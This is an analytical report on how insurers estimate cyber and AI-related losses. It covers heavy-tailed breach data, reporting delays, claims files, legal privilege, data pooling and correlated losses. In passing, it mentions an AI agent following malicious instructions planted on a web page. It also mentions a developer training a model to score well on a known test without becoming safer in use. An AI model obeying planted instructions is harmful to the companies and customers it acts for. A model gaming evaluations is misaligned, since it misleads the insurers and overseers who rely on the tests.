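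An infinite mean describes an average that tends to grow without limit as claims accumulate, although each real loss is finite because a company can lose only so much. Suppose that every loss is at least $10,000 and that *τ* is 0.5. One loss in 10 then exceeds $1 million, one in 100 exceeds $100 million, and one in 1,000 exceeds $10 billion. Losses between $10,000 and $1 million add $90,000 to the average, those between $1 million and $100 million add $900,000, and those between $100 million and $10 billion add $9 million. Losses in each higher band are rarer but add ten times as much, so the average has no upper limit.

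An insurer that averaged its past claims would see this:

| Claims collected | Typical average claim |
|---|---|
| 100 | $3.4 million |
| 1,000 | $35 million |
| 10,000 | $345 million |

More data normally makes an average more accurate, but here ten times as many claims makes the average about ten times as large, because a larger sample is more likely to include a bigger disaster. The insurer with 100 claims could not tell from those claims that its average was far too low.

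A policy limit protects the insurer from this problem. With the same losses and a $10 million limit, the average payment would be about $620,000, and the insurer's estimate would get closer to that figure with more claims. So claims payments can be a sound basis for pricing a policy even though they understate the largest losses.

Malavasi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an infinite mean could make some cyber risks uninsurable. In their example, a company worth $1 billion buys cover for malicious breaches. The policy pays at most $100 million per loss, yet they calculate that the insurer would need more than *e*^20 (about 485 million) times the company's wealth, which is far more than all the wealth in the world. The probable reason is that they set the premium at the most the client would be willing to pay, and no amount of wealth makes a policy worth selling if the premium is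 below the expected payout. Insurers sold breach cover profitably throughout most of the period.

### How solid is the infinite mean?

The study's appendix gives reason to doubt the infinite mean. Malavasi and colleagues tested whether several standard curves fit the losses in each of 14 categories. At the usual 5% level, the test rejected the lognormal, which is heavily skewed but always has a finite mean, in only three categories. For malicious breaches, the category in the uninsurable example, the lognormal fit very well, and the test rejected the generalized Pareto curve that produces the infinite mean. The Pareto curve does fit when limited to the largest 619 of the 719 losses, as in the main analysis. The data therefore can't show which curve is right, and the two lead to very different estimates for losses bigger than any on record.

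An insurer with a few hundred claims may gain little from knowing that the mean is finite. In a lognormal distribution with the same median and average as those breaches, the largest 1% of losses account for about two-thirds of the total cost. In a sample of 719, that is seven cases, and the average would change a great deal if two of them were missing.

Other researchers have reached different results. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) lists studies of data breaches that settled on four different curves, and one study of operational losses that found cyber losses less heavy-tailed than other kinds. Romanosky's study of 921 incidents found an average cost of $7.84 million and a median of $250,000, while another study found an average of $41 million and a median of $1.9 million. Malavasi and colleagues found that average and median losses had risen over time, but two earlier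 studies found that they had fallen.

### Breach notices and reporting delays

The disagreement arises partly because nobody outside the data companies knows exactly how they collect their cases. In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) point out that three widely used collections could all have grown even if the risk had stayed the same, because states passed laws at different times requiring companies to report breaches, the press paid more attention to cybersecurity, and the collections added new sources. Public lists of AI incidents have similar problems.

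Avanzi and colleagues instead used the breach notices that companies must send to state attorneys general under fixed rules. California, for example, has required a notice since 2012 for any breach that affects more than 500 of its residents. The researchers used eight states whose records give the dates of both the breach and the notice, so they could measure the delay and estimate how many breaches companies had not yet reported.

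Cyber loss data showed that companies were taking longer to report breaches. An actuary who overlooks this will underestimate the number of breaches in recent years. Suppose that companies used to report 80% of a year's breaches by the end of the next year. An actuary with 80 notices would divide by 0.8 and estimate 100 breaches. If the true number then rises to 130 but companies report only 60% of them in time, the actuary will have 78 notices and, still dividing by 0.8, will estimate about 98 breaches, fewer than before the 30% rise.

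After correcting for the delays, Avanzi and colleagues found that the number of breaches in all eight states was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterward. This is probably better evidence on frequency than the commercial collections, because the reporting rules stayed much the same within each state. But the notices don't include dollar costs, and the laws cover only personal information, so an attack that shuts down a factory without exposing anyone's data may never appear.

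### Working backward from prices

US insurers must file many of their prices with state regulators, and each price reflects the insurer's estimate of losses. Woods, working with Tyler Moore and Andrew Simpson, devised a way to infer that estimate from how the price changes with the coverage limit.

In this invented example, an insurer charges a shop $10,000 for cover up to $1 million, $13,000 for up to $2 million and $15,000 for up to $3 million. Each price is 1.5 times what the insurer expects to pay out.

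| Slice of loss | Extra price | Expected payout | Implied yearly chance of a loss that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $2 million | $3,000 | $2,000 | 0.20% |
| $2 million to $3 million | $2,000 | $1,333 | 0.13% |

Each slice is $1 million wide, so dividing its expected payout by $1 million gives the average chance that a loss reaches into it. That chance falls by a third from one slice to the next. A Pareto curve fitted to this decline has a tail index of about 0.76, which implies an infinite mean only if losses above $3 million follow the same curve. The filing has no prices above $3 million to test this.

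Woods applied the method to more than 6,000 prices from 26 filings, all for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in yearly revenue. Software adjusted the parameters of six types of curve until the predicted prices were as close as possible to those in the filings. The gamma curve, which has a finite mean, fit 16 of the 26 filings best, although its average error across all 26 was still 22%.

Averaging the best curves gave the retailer about a 0.55% chance each year of a loss between $1 million and $10 million, and an expected cyber liability loss of roughly $428,000 a year. The expected loss is hard to believe because more than half of it comes from losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, at least 20 times the retailer's revenue. Those losses come from extending a single insurer's curve far beyond the coverage limits it sold. Woods says that readers may prefer to leave out that insurer's filing.

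The prices behind this evidence were partly guesses. The method can recover what insurers believed, but many of them had copied their beliefs from competitors. The filings, which date from 2008 to 2018, imply that ransomware would cost the retailer $64,000 a year, about 15% of its expected liability losses. Within two years of the last filing, ransomware was the main reason for the industry's losses.

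### Claims files and the customers behind them

Claims show what the insured part of an incident actually cost. But claims reports from different insurers and brokers vary almost as much as the public data do, mainly because each firm has different customers.

Global Reinsurance describes a study by the broker Willis of 5,500 cyber claims from 95 countries between 2013 and January 2026. The average ransomware loss was $5.3 million. The largest was over $500 million, more than half of the roughly $1 billion that insurers paid on all 5,500 claims. *Cyber and E&O*, by the broker Aon, puts the average ransomware claim in 2025 at $713,000, up from $374,400 the year before. The insurer Coalition's average across all types of claim was $116,000 in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

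Customer size explains much of this. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, 98% of them from organizations with less than $2 billion in revenue. Among claims with a known cost, 66 of the smaller organizations' 8,936 claims (0.7%) reached $5 million, compared with 56 of the large companies' 235 (24%). Large companies accounted for less than 3% of these claims but almost half of those that reached $5 million. An insurer that covered only small firms would correctly conclude that losses of that size were very rare among its own customers.

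Trends also differ by firm size. Coalition's average claim fell by 19% in 2025, while Aon's average ransomware claim nearly doubled. Insurance Journal reported that the average cost of Chubb's claims stayed stable for small firms, rose considerably for midsize ones and rose even more for large ones. A single market-wide average would combine these trends and change whenever the mix of customers did.

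Most of these reports also lack a count of policies, but Coalition's gives a claim frequency of 1.54% among more than 100,000 policyholders. NAIC, the association of state regulators, collects counts from insurers across the country. Its *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) lists 33,561 claims in 2023 on about 4.37 million policies, or 0.77%. The figures in its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) imply about 46,900 claims in 2024 on the same number of policies, or 1.07%. Coalition's rate is higher partly because more than half of the policies NAIC counts are small cyber additions to other policies.

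Claim totals also depend on how insurers count. In NAIC's 2024 data, US insurers paid on 9,941 of the 38,496 claims they closed, about a quarter. Excess insurers, which pay only after a loss uses up another insurer's limit, paid on the smallest share, closing more than 20 claims without payment for each one they paid. Large companies often buy several layers of cover from different insurers, so one attack can lead to a claim with each of them. NAIC also changed its reporting form for 2024, which could account for part of the increase in claims.

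### The shift from data breaches to ransomware

In the decade before 2018, the typical costly cyber loss came from a stolen database. Criminals wanted payment card numbers, large retailers and card processors had the most of them, and customers and banks sued afterward. According to Woods and Wolff, many insurers found that bringing in a lawyer early was the best way to limit the cost of a breach, and they set up their response services accordingly.

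Ransomware changed which companies suffered cyber losses and what kinds of losses they had. Attackers lock a company's files and demand money for the key, so any company that needs its computers is a possible target. Much of the cost is the victim's own lost business, recovery work and ransom, whereas much of it previously came from lawsuits. Criminals then began stealing the data too and threatening to publish it.

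The change shows up in the loss ratios that insurers report to NAIC. The average for standalone cyber policies was 42% for 2015 to 2019 and rose to 73% in 2020, according to the credit rating agency Fitch (Carrier Management, 2021). For all cyber policies together, Aon's figures in *Number of US Cyber Insurers, Premiums, and Loss Ratio Grew in 2020* (2021) show a rise from 45% to 67%. The figures for later years below come from Fitch by way of Insurance Journal, from Aon, and from the rating agency AM Best in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The 2021 figure is the premium-weighted average for 14 large insurers in Woods and Wolff's table.

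| Year | Loss ratio | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 42% on average | Standalone policies |
| 2019 | 45% | All cyber policies |
| 2020 | 67% | All cyber policies |
| 2021 | 67% | 14 large insurers |
| 2022 | 43% | Standalone policies |
| 2023 | 41% | All cyber policies |
| 2024 | 49% | All cyber policies |
| 2025 | 53% | All cyber policies |

Average loss ratios hide wide differences between insurers. In 2020 the loss ratios of the 20 largest groups ran from 24.6% to 114.1%, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021). A single insurer's history can be an even less reliable guide. NAIC lists the Starr group's loss ratio as 0% on about $260 million in premiums in 2023, and 96% on almost the same premiums in 2024.

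Cyber insurers' loss ratio fell after 2021, even though they paid more in claims in 2022 than in 2020. They had raised prices steeply and demanded better security from customers. Premiums written by US-based insurers rose from $2.75 billion in 2020 to $7.26 billion in 2022, while the number of policies fell slightly. Even a 40% loss ratio on the roughly $6 billion of premiums earned in 2022 would mean $2.4 billion in claims, compared with about $1.6 billion in 2020.

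### What a model from before the shift would have predicted

At the end of 2019, an actuary might have predicted the next year's claims by multiplying premiums by the historical loss ratio. Prices rose only about 2.5% on average in 2020, so premiums were a reasonable stand-in for the amount of insured activity.

| | All cyber policies | Standalone policies |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums earned in 2020 | $2.43 billion | $1.42 billion |
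| Loss ratio from history | 45% (2019) | 42% (2015–2019) |
| Predicted claims cost | $1.09 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Actual loss ratio | 67% | 73% |
| Actual claims cost | $1.63 billion | $1.04 billion |
| Actual cost above prediction | 49% | 74% |

The standalone prediction used five years of data and did worse than the one that used a single year.

The model's error was mainly in the severity of claims, not their frequency. Aon found that claim frequency stayed flat in 2020, so the actuary would have predicted the number of claims about right. But the average claim rose 53%, from $48,709 to $74,354, which is enough to explain the whole gap for all cyber policies. An insurer that tracked only the number of claims would have missed this increase.

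Refitting the model each year would not have corrected the error quickly. Adding 2020 to the standalone average raises it only from 42% to 47%, well short of the 67% that the large insurers reported for 2021. An insurer that used only the latest two years would have expected about 67% for 2022, when the ratio was actually in the 40s. The 2022 error came largely from the insurers' own price rises, which an actuary can allow for, but nobody could have allowed for the 2021 error using breach claims alone.

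Better statistics might not have helped either. In Malavasi and colleagues' example, the wealth an insurer needed to cover extortion, which includes ransomware, fell within three years from about 1,100 times the client's wealth to a fraction of it. Extortion seemed to be getting easier to insure. But the estimate rested on 110 cases with a median loss of about $10,000, and the data ended in July 2020, midway through what was then the worst year for cyber insurers.

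The mix of losses is changing again. AM Best reports that claims by third parties, such as customers who sue over their data, are rising by 30% and take longer to settle, so the 53% ratio for 2025 may well increase. Prices had fallen for eight straight quarters by early 2026, which is also pushing the ratio up. Willis found that AI was not yet a separate cause of cyber claims but was making fraud and ransomware worse. Claims Journal's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Could Show Holes in Short Term, Says Fitch* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Fitch expected newly found software flaws would probably outnumber fixes for a while because of AI systems such as Anthropic's Mythos. If that happens, past ransomware claims would understate future ones.

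### How long does an AI claims history stay useful?

Cyber insurers had about ten years of breach claims before ransomware made those claims a poor guide to future losses. Developers replace AI models within months, so an insurer may not have time to collect a useful claims history for any one model.

If 1,000 insured companies use the same model for six months before its successor comes out, the insurer has 500 policy-years of data. At a true rate of 3 claims per 1,000 policy-years, it can expect 1.5 claims. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, it would need around 100 claims, which would take 67,000 companies over the same six months. Some of the claims would also arrive long after the model had been replaced.

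The insurer could combine claims from several models and give older claims less weight. If it halved the weight with each six-month generation, even 20 years of claims would give an estimate no more precise than 18 months of equally weighted claims would. Halving is an arbitrary choice, and reducing the weight more slowly would make the estimate steadier but slower to reflect a change.

New software doesn't necessarily make old claims useless. Companies replaced a great deal of software between 2012 and 2019, yet Avanzi and colleagues found that the number of breaches stayed fairly stable. The loss ratio for standalone cyber insurance averaged 42% over five years and returned to about that level in 2022, after prices and security requirements had changed. The pattern broke in 2020 because criminals found a more profitable way to attack the same kinds of systems. How quickly claims become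 outdated therefore depends on what causes the losses, not only on when the software was released.

When an airline's chatbot misstates refund rules, the cost of the error depends mostly on the ticket price and what a court awards. Woods makes a similar point about cyber insurance, where the causes of loss were new but courts still decided liability and lost revenue still determined the cost of an interruption. Claims from older chatbots would remain a fair guide to the cost per error for years, while the number of errors could change with every release. When AI helps criminals, the cost per attack can change just as fast, as it did with ransomware. An insurer would do well to analyze these two kinds of claims separately.

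### Test results as a supplement

For accidental errors, frequency is the part of the claims history that goes out of date fastest, and tests can supply it. An insurer can give the old and new models the same questions before any customer uses the new one. A tester can run 10,000 chatbot conversations in a day, while claims accumulate far more slowly. Woods estimates that if 0.3% of organizations have a cyber incident each year, a trial would need more than 8,600 organizations to show that a security product halves that rate.

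Banks have already combined evidence this way for operational losses, such as those from fraud and computer failures, which are also rare and heavy-tailed. Malavasi and colleagues note that the Basel II international banking rules required banks' internal models to use their own loss records, outside data, experts' scenarios, and information on current business conditions and controls.

A simple version for AI would multiply the old claim rate by the ratio of the test results. In this invented example, the old model made 40 serious errors in 10,000 test conversations, and its users had 3 claims per 1,000 policy-years. The new model makes 20 errors in the same test. The predicted claim rate is

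3 × (20 / 40) = 1.5 per 1,000 policy-years

Random variation in the two test counts alone gives a 95% range of about 0.9 to 2.6, and uncertainty in the old claim rate widens it. A bigger test would cheaply reduce the uncertainty from the test counts.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that half as many test errors means half as many claims. If companies give the better model twice as many conversations, the rate per policy-year goes back to 3. If they give it harder work, such as medical questions instead of opening hours, the rate could go higher. A developer might also train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in use. Woods cites as a warning the Common Criteria scheme for testing computer security products, where sellers had a reason to choose the most lenient evaluator. An insurer that relies on tests should therefore choose the tester itself and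 keep the questions private.

Tests also miss failures that nobody has thought of. In 2018 an insurer could have carefully tested how well companies protected their card numbers and still learned little about how long a factory could run without its computers. Tests don't measure the cost of errors either. When losses are heavy-tailed, a few cases may account for most of the cost, and a test that finds 20 errors can't show which would have cost $50 and which $50 million. Even old claims are better evidence of unforeseen failures and of how much errors cost.

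Insurers could reasonably use tests to adjust an AI claim rate from one model to the next, provided they keep comparing the predictions with later claims. If the test ratio had roughly predicted the change in claims for four successive models, an insurer would have some reason to trust it for the fifth. This comparison requires knowing which model each company was using when its loss happened.

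## Why causes go missing from claims files and who may see them

Claims files seldom contain details of what caused a loss. An adjuster has to establish what the loss cost and whether the policy covers it, and can often do both without learning exactly what went wrong. Even when cyber insurers pay specialists to investigate an attack, they often never see written findings, because lawyers advise against providing them.

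### Who runs a breach investigation

Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people for *Lessons Lost* about what happens after a cyberattack: 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders (the technicians who stop an attack and trace how it happened), 16 people who worked in insurance and five others, including regulators. The interviewees came from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the response firms that had more than two partnerships with cyber insurers.

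After an attack, the customer calls the insurer's hotline, and a law firm usually answers. The law firm recommends a response firm from the insurer's approved list. Firms on the list have typically agreed to charge about 30% below the market rate. The lawyer often hires the response firm on the customer's behalf. One law firm had partnerships with 80% of the insurers in the study.

Lawyers took on this role largely because of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. Customers suing over stolen data would want a report that blames the theft on outdated software. Two rules can let the company withhold such a report. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with a consultant whose help the lawyer needs to give it. Work-product protection covers material a lawyer or consultant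 prepares because they expect a lawsuit.

Courts have become less willing to apply either rule to breach reports. In 2020 a US court ruled that the bank Capital One could not withhold a report by the security firm Mandiant. According to LexBlog, the work Mandiant agreed to do after the breach was nearly identical to the work it had agreed to in 2015. The report also went to many employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's auditor.

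Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes similar rulings against the law firm Clark Hill in 2021 and Samsung in 2024. It advises companies to pay the investigators from the legal budget, limit who reads the report and keep advice on fixing the problem out of it. It also warns that a company can lose the privilege by sharing the report with its insurer.

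### What insurers receive

Most of the lawyers Woods and colleagues interviewed discouraged formal reports. One said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and that fewer than 25% did after it. A responder said that a formal report was requested in fewer than 5% of cases. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report (a written technical account of the attack) in fewer than 5% of its claims.

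Lawyers also influenced the reports that were written. Some edited them line by line over video calls, and one argued at length with the investigators over whether a report could call a server "vulnerable". Most lawyers preferred to hear recommendations aloud or see them on slides, because a written list of missing defenses could help prove negligence. A responder said investigators learn never to comment on a client's security, even when the client's password is "passw0rd".

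*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), a legal article from the same project, reports that insurers usually got a phone call instead, in which the lawyer answered factual questions. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but refused to hand over copies or allow photographs. An underwriter who rebuilt a pricing model after the ransomware losses of 2020 admitted working from personal understanding and "not from real data".

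The few reports that insurers see can mislead them, because the reports are not a random sample. Woods and colleagues quote a responder who said that only the most sophisticated clients still ask for reports, and only for the most complicated incidents. Suppose an insurer has 950 small claims and 50 large ones, and stolen passwords started 60% of the small attacks but 20% of the large ones. Stolen passwords account for 58% of all claims. An insurer with reports on only the large ones would put the figure at 20% and might decide that stronger logins were a low priority.

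Insurers mostly accepted this arrangement. They often pay for the lawsuits that follow a breach, so a damaging report could cost them money too. They also feared losing customers if they demanded more. Claims staff were less interested in the reports than underwriters were, and one insurer told Schwarcz and colleagues that most insurers don't know how to read them.

Some insurers had begun to push back by 2022. One foreign insurer refused to pay until it received the report, and another had drafted a policy clause requiring customers to hand over everything their investigators wrote. A third talked to customers after paying their claims, hoping they would then speak freely, but often they still didn't. Sauerwein, Zollner and colleagues write in *From Cyber Risk Transfer to Resilience* that some policies now let the insurer run its own investigation and keep the results within a small group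 of its staff.

### The case for saying little in writing

Lawyers defend these habits mainly by pointing to the cost of a lawsuit. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* calls an unprotected report a "roadmap for plaintiffs", and Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* warns that such documents can make it harder to settle on good terms with regulators or private plaintiffs. Both firms sell this advice, but the danger is real for a company that has lost millions of customer records.

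Early findings can also be wrong. One lawyer said a chief executive had concluded that attackers got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack began before that machine was compromised. Other lawyers said investigators strayed from the facts into opinion, and that their recommendations were often obvious or sales pitches for their own products. Most lawyers believed clients were just as likely to act on spoken advice as on written advice.

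Responders disagreed, saying that IT staff use written reports to get money for security and to track repairs, and that without a record it is hard to reconstruct an attack months later. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that lawyers overestimate the legal risk, since few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits and few of those suits reach discovery. The law firms most committed to secrecy also tend to handle small incidents for insurers, where a costly suit is less likely. Making privilege central to incident response helps those firms keep control of the work.

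Neither study measured whether companies with written reports suffer fewer attacks later. Woods and colleagues present the interviewees' views on this only as opinions, because each profession had a reason not to blame itself. They also didn't record how many people declined an interview. The evidence that insurers seldom get reports is stronger, because lawyers, responders and insurers all described it.

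### What insurers collect themselves

Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020), in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, held a 90-minute focus group with 12 cyber insurance professionals in the UK, including underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists. They asked what data insurers gather at each stage of a policy and what other data the participants would like.

| Stage | What insurers gathered | What was missing |
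|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Revenue, number of staff, industry, personal records held, security measures, past losses | Whether the security measures worked; for small firms, often anything beyond an application form |
| During the policy | Very little, mainly news of large acquisitions | Changes to computer systems, small acquisitions |
| After an incident | The cause, the sequence of events, the costs, and a check against the application | An easy way to store and search this information |

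The application forms could produce bad data. A form might ask, yes or no, whether a company tests its defenses every quarter, and a company that tests every month might have to answer no. During the policy, customers often had to report an acquisition only if it exceeded a threshold such as 15% of revenue. A university could therefore buy a small payment processor, which would greatly change its risk, without telling the insurer. A company that switched its chatbot to a new AI model mid-policy would be even less likely to report it.

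After an incident, these insurers could learn a lot about it, partly from the response team. But the market's standard claims platform had no easy way to record the type of attack or the malware involved, so staff sent those details by email. Even if someone at the insurer knew what caused each loss, nobody could search the claims to count how many losses had the same cause.

This access to information seems to contradict what Woods and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is geography, since they mainly studied the US and heard that lawyers are less central elsewhere. Timing may matter too, because the focus group's findings appeared in 2020, before the Capital One ruling could have had much effect. Those findings also come from a single group of only twelve people, and the insurer AXIS paid for the research.

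### Why insurers keep their data apart

Nurse and colleagues also asked whether insurers could build a shared dataset, and none of the participants thought it would work. An actuary asked why a company that had invested heavily to lead the market should help others compete with it. Another said that some clients didn't want even their own broker to have their information, and called people "insanely protective". The participants disagreed about what the dataset should include. One thought that industry, revenue, and the numbers of employees and customers gave 80% of what insurers need to set a price, while a claims specialist wanted past incidents and a breakdown of their costs.

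Ten insurers with a dozen claims each could estimate a claim rate much more precisely by pooling their records than any of them could alone. Pooling helps even more with individual causes. If a quarter of the claims came from one kind of failure, each insurer would have about three examples and the pool would have 30.

US law mostly permits insurers to pool claims data. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where the states regulate it. Trout and colleagues conclude that antitrust law is no barrier to pooling and attribute the lack of it to competition among insurers. Agreeing on policy wording or minimum security requirements is legally harder because it comes closer to competitors deciding together what to sell.

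In June 2021 seven large insurers (AIG, AXIS, Beazley, Chubb, The Hartford, Liberty Mutual and Travelers) set up a jointly owned company, CyberAcuView, to pool their cyber data. The company was to work under strict antitrust review (Carrier Management, 2021). *Cyber Insurance Underwriters Launch Risk Mitigation Company* (MSSP Alert) lists analyzing attack trends and spreading good practice among its aims. The focus group's unanimous doubts had been too pessimistic, at least for big insurers after a year of heavy ransomware losses.

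CyberAcuView gathers data from about 40% to 50% of the US cyber market, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*. Members receive analysis of the combined data on a "give-to-get" basis, meaning that an insurer has to contribute data to get the results.

Outsiders get much less information. In September 2023 CyberAcuView and Perils, a Swiss provider of catastrophe data, launched an index of US cyber losses. Insurance Journal reported that it covers only events that hit more than one insurer and more than one policyholder and cost the industry over $500 million. According to Life Insurance International, the figures are published at least six months after the event and revised quarterly for up to three years. The index helps investors and reinsurers who want to trade the risk of a very large event. It can't show how often ordinary firms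 have claims, what caused them or which security measures the victims lacked, although the files of CyberAcuView's members may contain some of that information.

Verisk runs a second pool, the Cyber Data Exchange. Its paper *Strength in Numbers* compares an insurer that relies only on its own data to someone looking through a keyhole. Verisk has an interest in recruiting members, but the comparison is fair for an insurer with a dozen claims.

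### What an AI claim file would need

An AI claim file needs enough detail for a stranger to work out what the system did and why. Suppose a hotel chain's AI agent wrongly refunds $600,000 of bookings in one afternoon. An ordinary file would contain the amount, the date and the type of policy. A more useful one would contain entries like these:

| Information | Example | What an insurer could learn from many such files |
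|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, and an update two days earlier | Whether claims rise after updates |
| Task and permissions | Handles refund requests; pays up to $500 without approval | Which uses of AI lead to losses |
| Instructions and data | The chain's standing instructions, and the refund policy that the agent looked up | Whether errors come from the model or from the company's setup |
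| Logs | Every request, answer and payment, with times | The order of events |
| Human review | One employee approved 400 refunds averaging $1,500 in an hour | Whether review works in practice |
| Amount of use | 90,000 refund requests that year | The number of claims per request |

The entry on human review needs more than a yes or no. The chain could truthfully say that a person approved every large refund, even though that person spent only nine seconds on each. Every policyholder, including those without a claim, would have to report how much they use AI.

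Trout and colleagues explain how an investigator might tell whether the model or the company's setup was at fault. The investigator would give the same input to the underlying model without the company's own software, then check the company's instructions, any extra training data and the documents the system retrieved. An insurer may exclude losses that start with the model's developer, but it couldn't enforce that exclusion without the logs needed for these checks.

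The test may miss an error because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If an error appears in 1% of runs, 100 repetitions have only about a 63% chance of producing it, and the investigator would need about 300 for a 95% chance. The developer may also have withdrawn that version by the time of the test. If an agent followed malicious instructions on a web page that has since changed, the investigator would need a copy of the page from the hotel's logs.

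### The proposal for a shared AI incident database

In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose that insurers and reinsurers build a shared database of AI incidents, modeled on CyberAcuView. It would combine public reports with insurers' private records and use the same categories for every entry. They suggest fields for the type of system, the model and product version, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the parties, the root causes, and evidence such as logs and redacted transcripts. They leave the detailed template to a later paper. For major claims, insurers would encourage or require a structured report as a condition of settlement.

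One argument is that insurers have less reason to keep AI data to themselves than cyber data, because AI changes so fast that old records soon lose their value, and because a chatbot's error rate would not help a hacker. The second point is sound for accidental errors but weaker for security flaws, which attackers could exploit in other companies' systems.

Data that lose value within months are worth sharing only if the pool works quickly. If the pool took as long to publish as the cyber loss index does, its data would often cover models that companies had already replaced. Insurers would also benefit unevenly. Trout's employer, AIUC, is a new insurer with few claims of its own, so it would gain more from a pool than an insurer with a large book of business. The actuary in the focus group raised this objection.

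A contract can require customers from the start to share what an investigation finds. Companies that accept payment cards, for example, agree in advance to have a certified investigator examine a breach of card data and report to the card industry's council. Schwarcz and colleagues note that after its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain the card investigation, while a separate investigation for its lawyers stayed protected from disclosure. The law firm Debevoise still recommends such parallel investigations, but none of the lawyers interviewed ran them, mostly because of the cost.

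### What a legal duty to report would add

Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary sharing will ever bring in near misses that could embarrass a developer, so they want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and sets reporting duties for developers of general-purpose models, but much of that information will go only to regulators. For the US, Trout and colleagues suggest cyber rules as a template, such as state laws on breach notices and the securities regulator's disclosure rules for listed companies.

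Mandatory reports would include harms that no policy covers and, like breach notices, would follow a fixed rule about what counts. They might also omit dollar costs, as breach notices do, and they wouldn't show how much companies used AI without trouble.

Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many incidents both miss. Suppose regulators have 200 serious incidents on file, insurers have 100, and 40 appear on both lists. The insurers' list includes 20% of the regulators' incidents. If it includes the same share of all incidents, the true total is 100 / 0.2, or 500, and 240 of them are on neither list. The largest incidents are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low. To find the overlap, regulators and insurers would have to match companies by name, so someone would need permission to see both lists.

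### Cost, privacy and lawsuits

Detailed files cost money, and the focus group's underwriters already worried that small customers would go elsewhere if an application form required too much information. Trout and colleagues concede that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation. An insurer could instead investigate a random sample. If each investigation costs $30,000, investigating 2,000 claims would cost $60 million, while investigating 100 of them chosen at random would cost $3 million. If 30 of those 100 had a particular cause, the 95% confidence interval for its share of all claims would be about 21% to 40%. The insurer would have to choose the sample as claims arrive, before companies delete their logs.

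Privacy is a harder problem for AI logs than for most claims data, because a chatbot's transcripts can contain customers' medical or financial details. Sauerwein and colleagues list confidentiality and the EU's data protection law among the obstacles to sharing cyber data. Trout and colleagues call the problem of anonymizing and aggregating incident data "eminently solvable". That is plausible for totals, but an unusual incident is easy to trace to a company even when the company's name is removed. Insurers could pool coded entries, such as the model version and the type of error, and keep the transcripts themselves.

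Fear of lawsuits is the objection most likely to keep causes out of claims files. Trout and colleagues see no reason why AI investigations would avoid the problem seen in cyber insurance. Logs do give AI one advantage. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, and logs that a company keeps as part of its normal business are generally open to discovery anyway. The company therefore loses much less legal protection by sharing them with an insurer than by sharing an expert's opinion. It might respond by keeping fewer logs, unless its insurance policy required it to keep them.

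Schwarcz and colleagues propose a change in the law to deal with the opinions as well. Investigators' work after a breach would be confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired them, and in return the company would have to disclose a standard set of facts about the attack. Woods and colleagues warn that confidentiality alone would make it harder for consumers and shareholders to win compensation from careless companies. Whether victims would be better off would depend on which facts companies had to disclose.

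## How one shared failure can make past claims misleading

Insurers can measure ordinary losses more precisely by pooling their claims, but their records all cover the same years. If no disaster struck many companies at once during those years, none of the records will include one. Even complete and accurate claims records are therefore a poor guide to correlated losses, the insurers' term for losses that hit many policyholders at once from a shared cause.

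### Ten quiet years

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year from causes that don't affect the others. That gives about 10 claims a year. Many of the customers also depend on the same supplier, which has a 2% chance each year of failing and causing claims on 400 policies. The shared failure adds an average of 0.02 × 400 = 8 claims a year, so the true average is about 18.

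After ten years the insurer calculates a rate from its files. The chance that the supplier never failed in that time is 0.98^10, or 82%. If it never failed, the files hold about 100 claims, and the insurer estimates 10 a year. The Poisson method described earlier gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 12, which looks precise but is well below 18. The method assumes that claims happen independently, and ten years without a supplier failure would provide no evidence against that assumption.

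If the supplier did fail, the record misleads in the other direction.

| Supplier failures in ten years | Chance | Yearly claims the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | About 10 |
| One | 17% | About 50 |
| Two or more | Under 2% | 90 or more |

Almost no ten-year record would suggest 18. More customers would not help, because an insurer with 10,000 policies would still have an 82% chance of seeing no failure in ten years. The insurer would need a longer record, about 150 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

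The danger is that 400 claims arrive together, even though each could be of ordinary size. This differs from a heavy tail, where a few single losses are enormous. Years with few claims can also tempt insurers to sell more coverage. Woods and Wolff write that the lack of claims on early cyber policies added to insurers' optimism about the product.

### Correlation within a firm and between firms

In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) asked which computer risks insurers could cover despite this problem. They distinguished internal correlation, the tendency of systems inside one firm to fail together, from global correlation, the tendency of different firms to have losses together. An insider attack has high internal and low global correlation, because a disloyal employee can wreck much of one company's network but has no access to anyone else's.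 A worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, can have high correlation of both kinds. For example, Mydoom, which spread by email and ran on Windows, infected an estimated million computers within five days.

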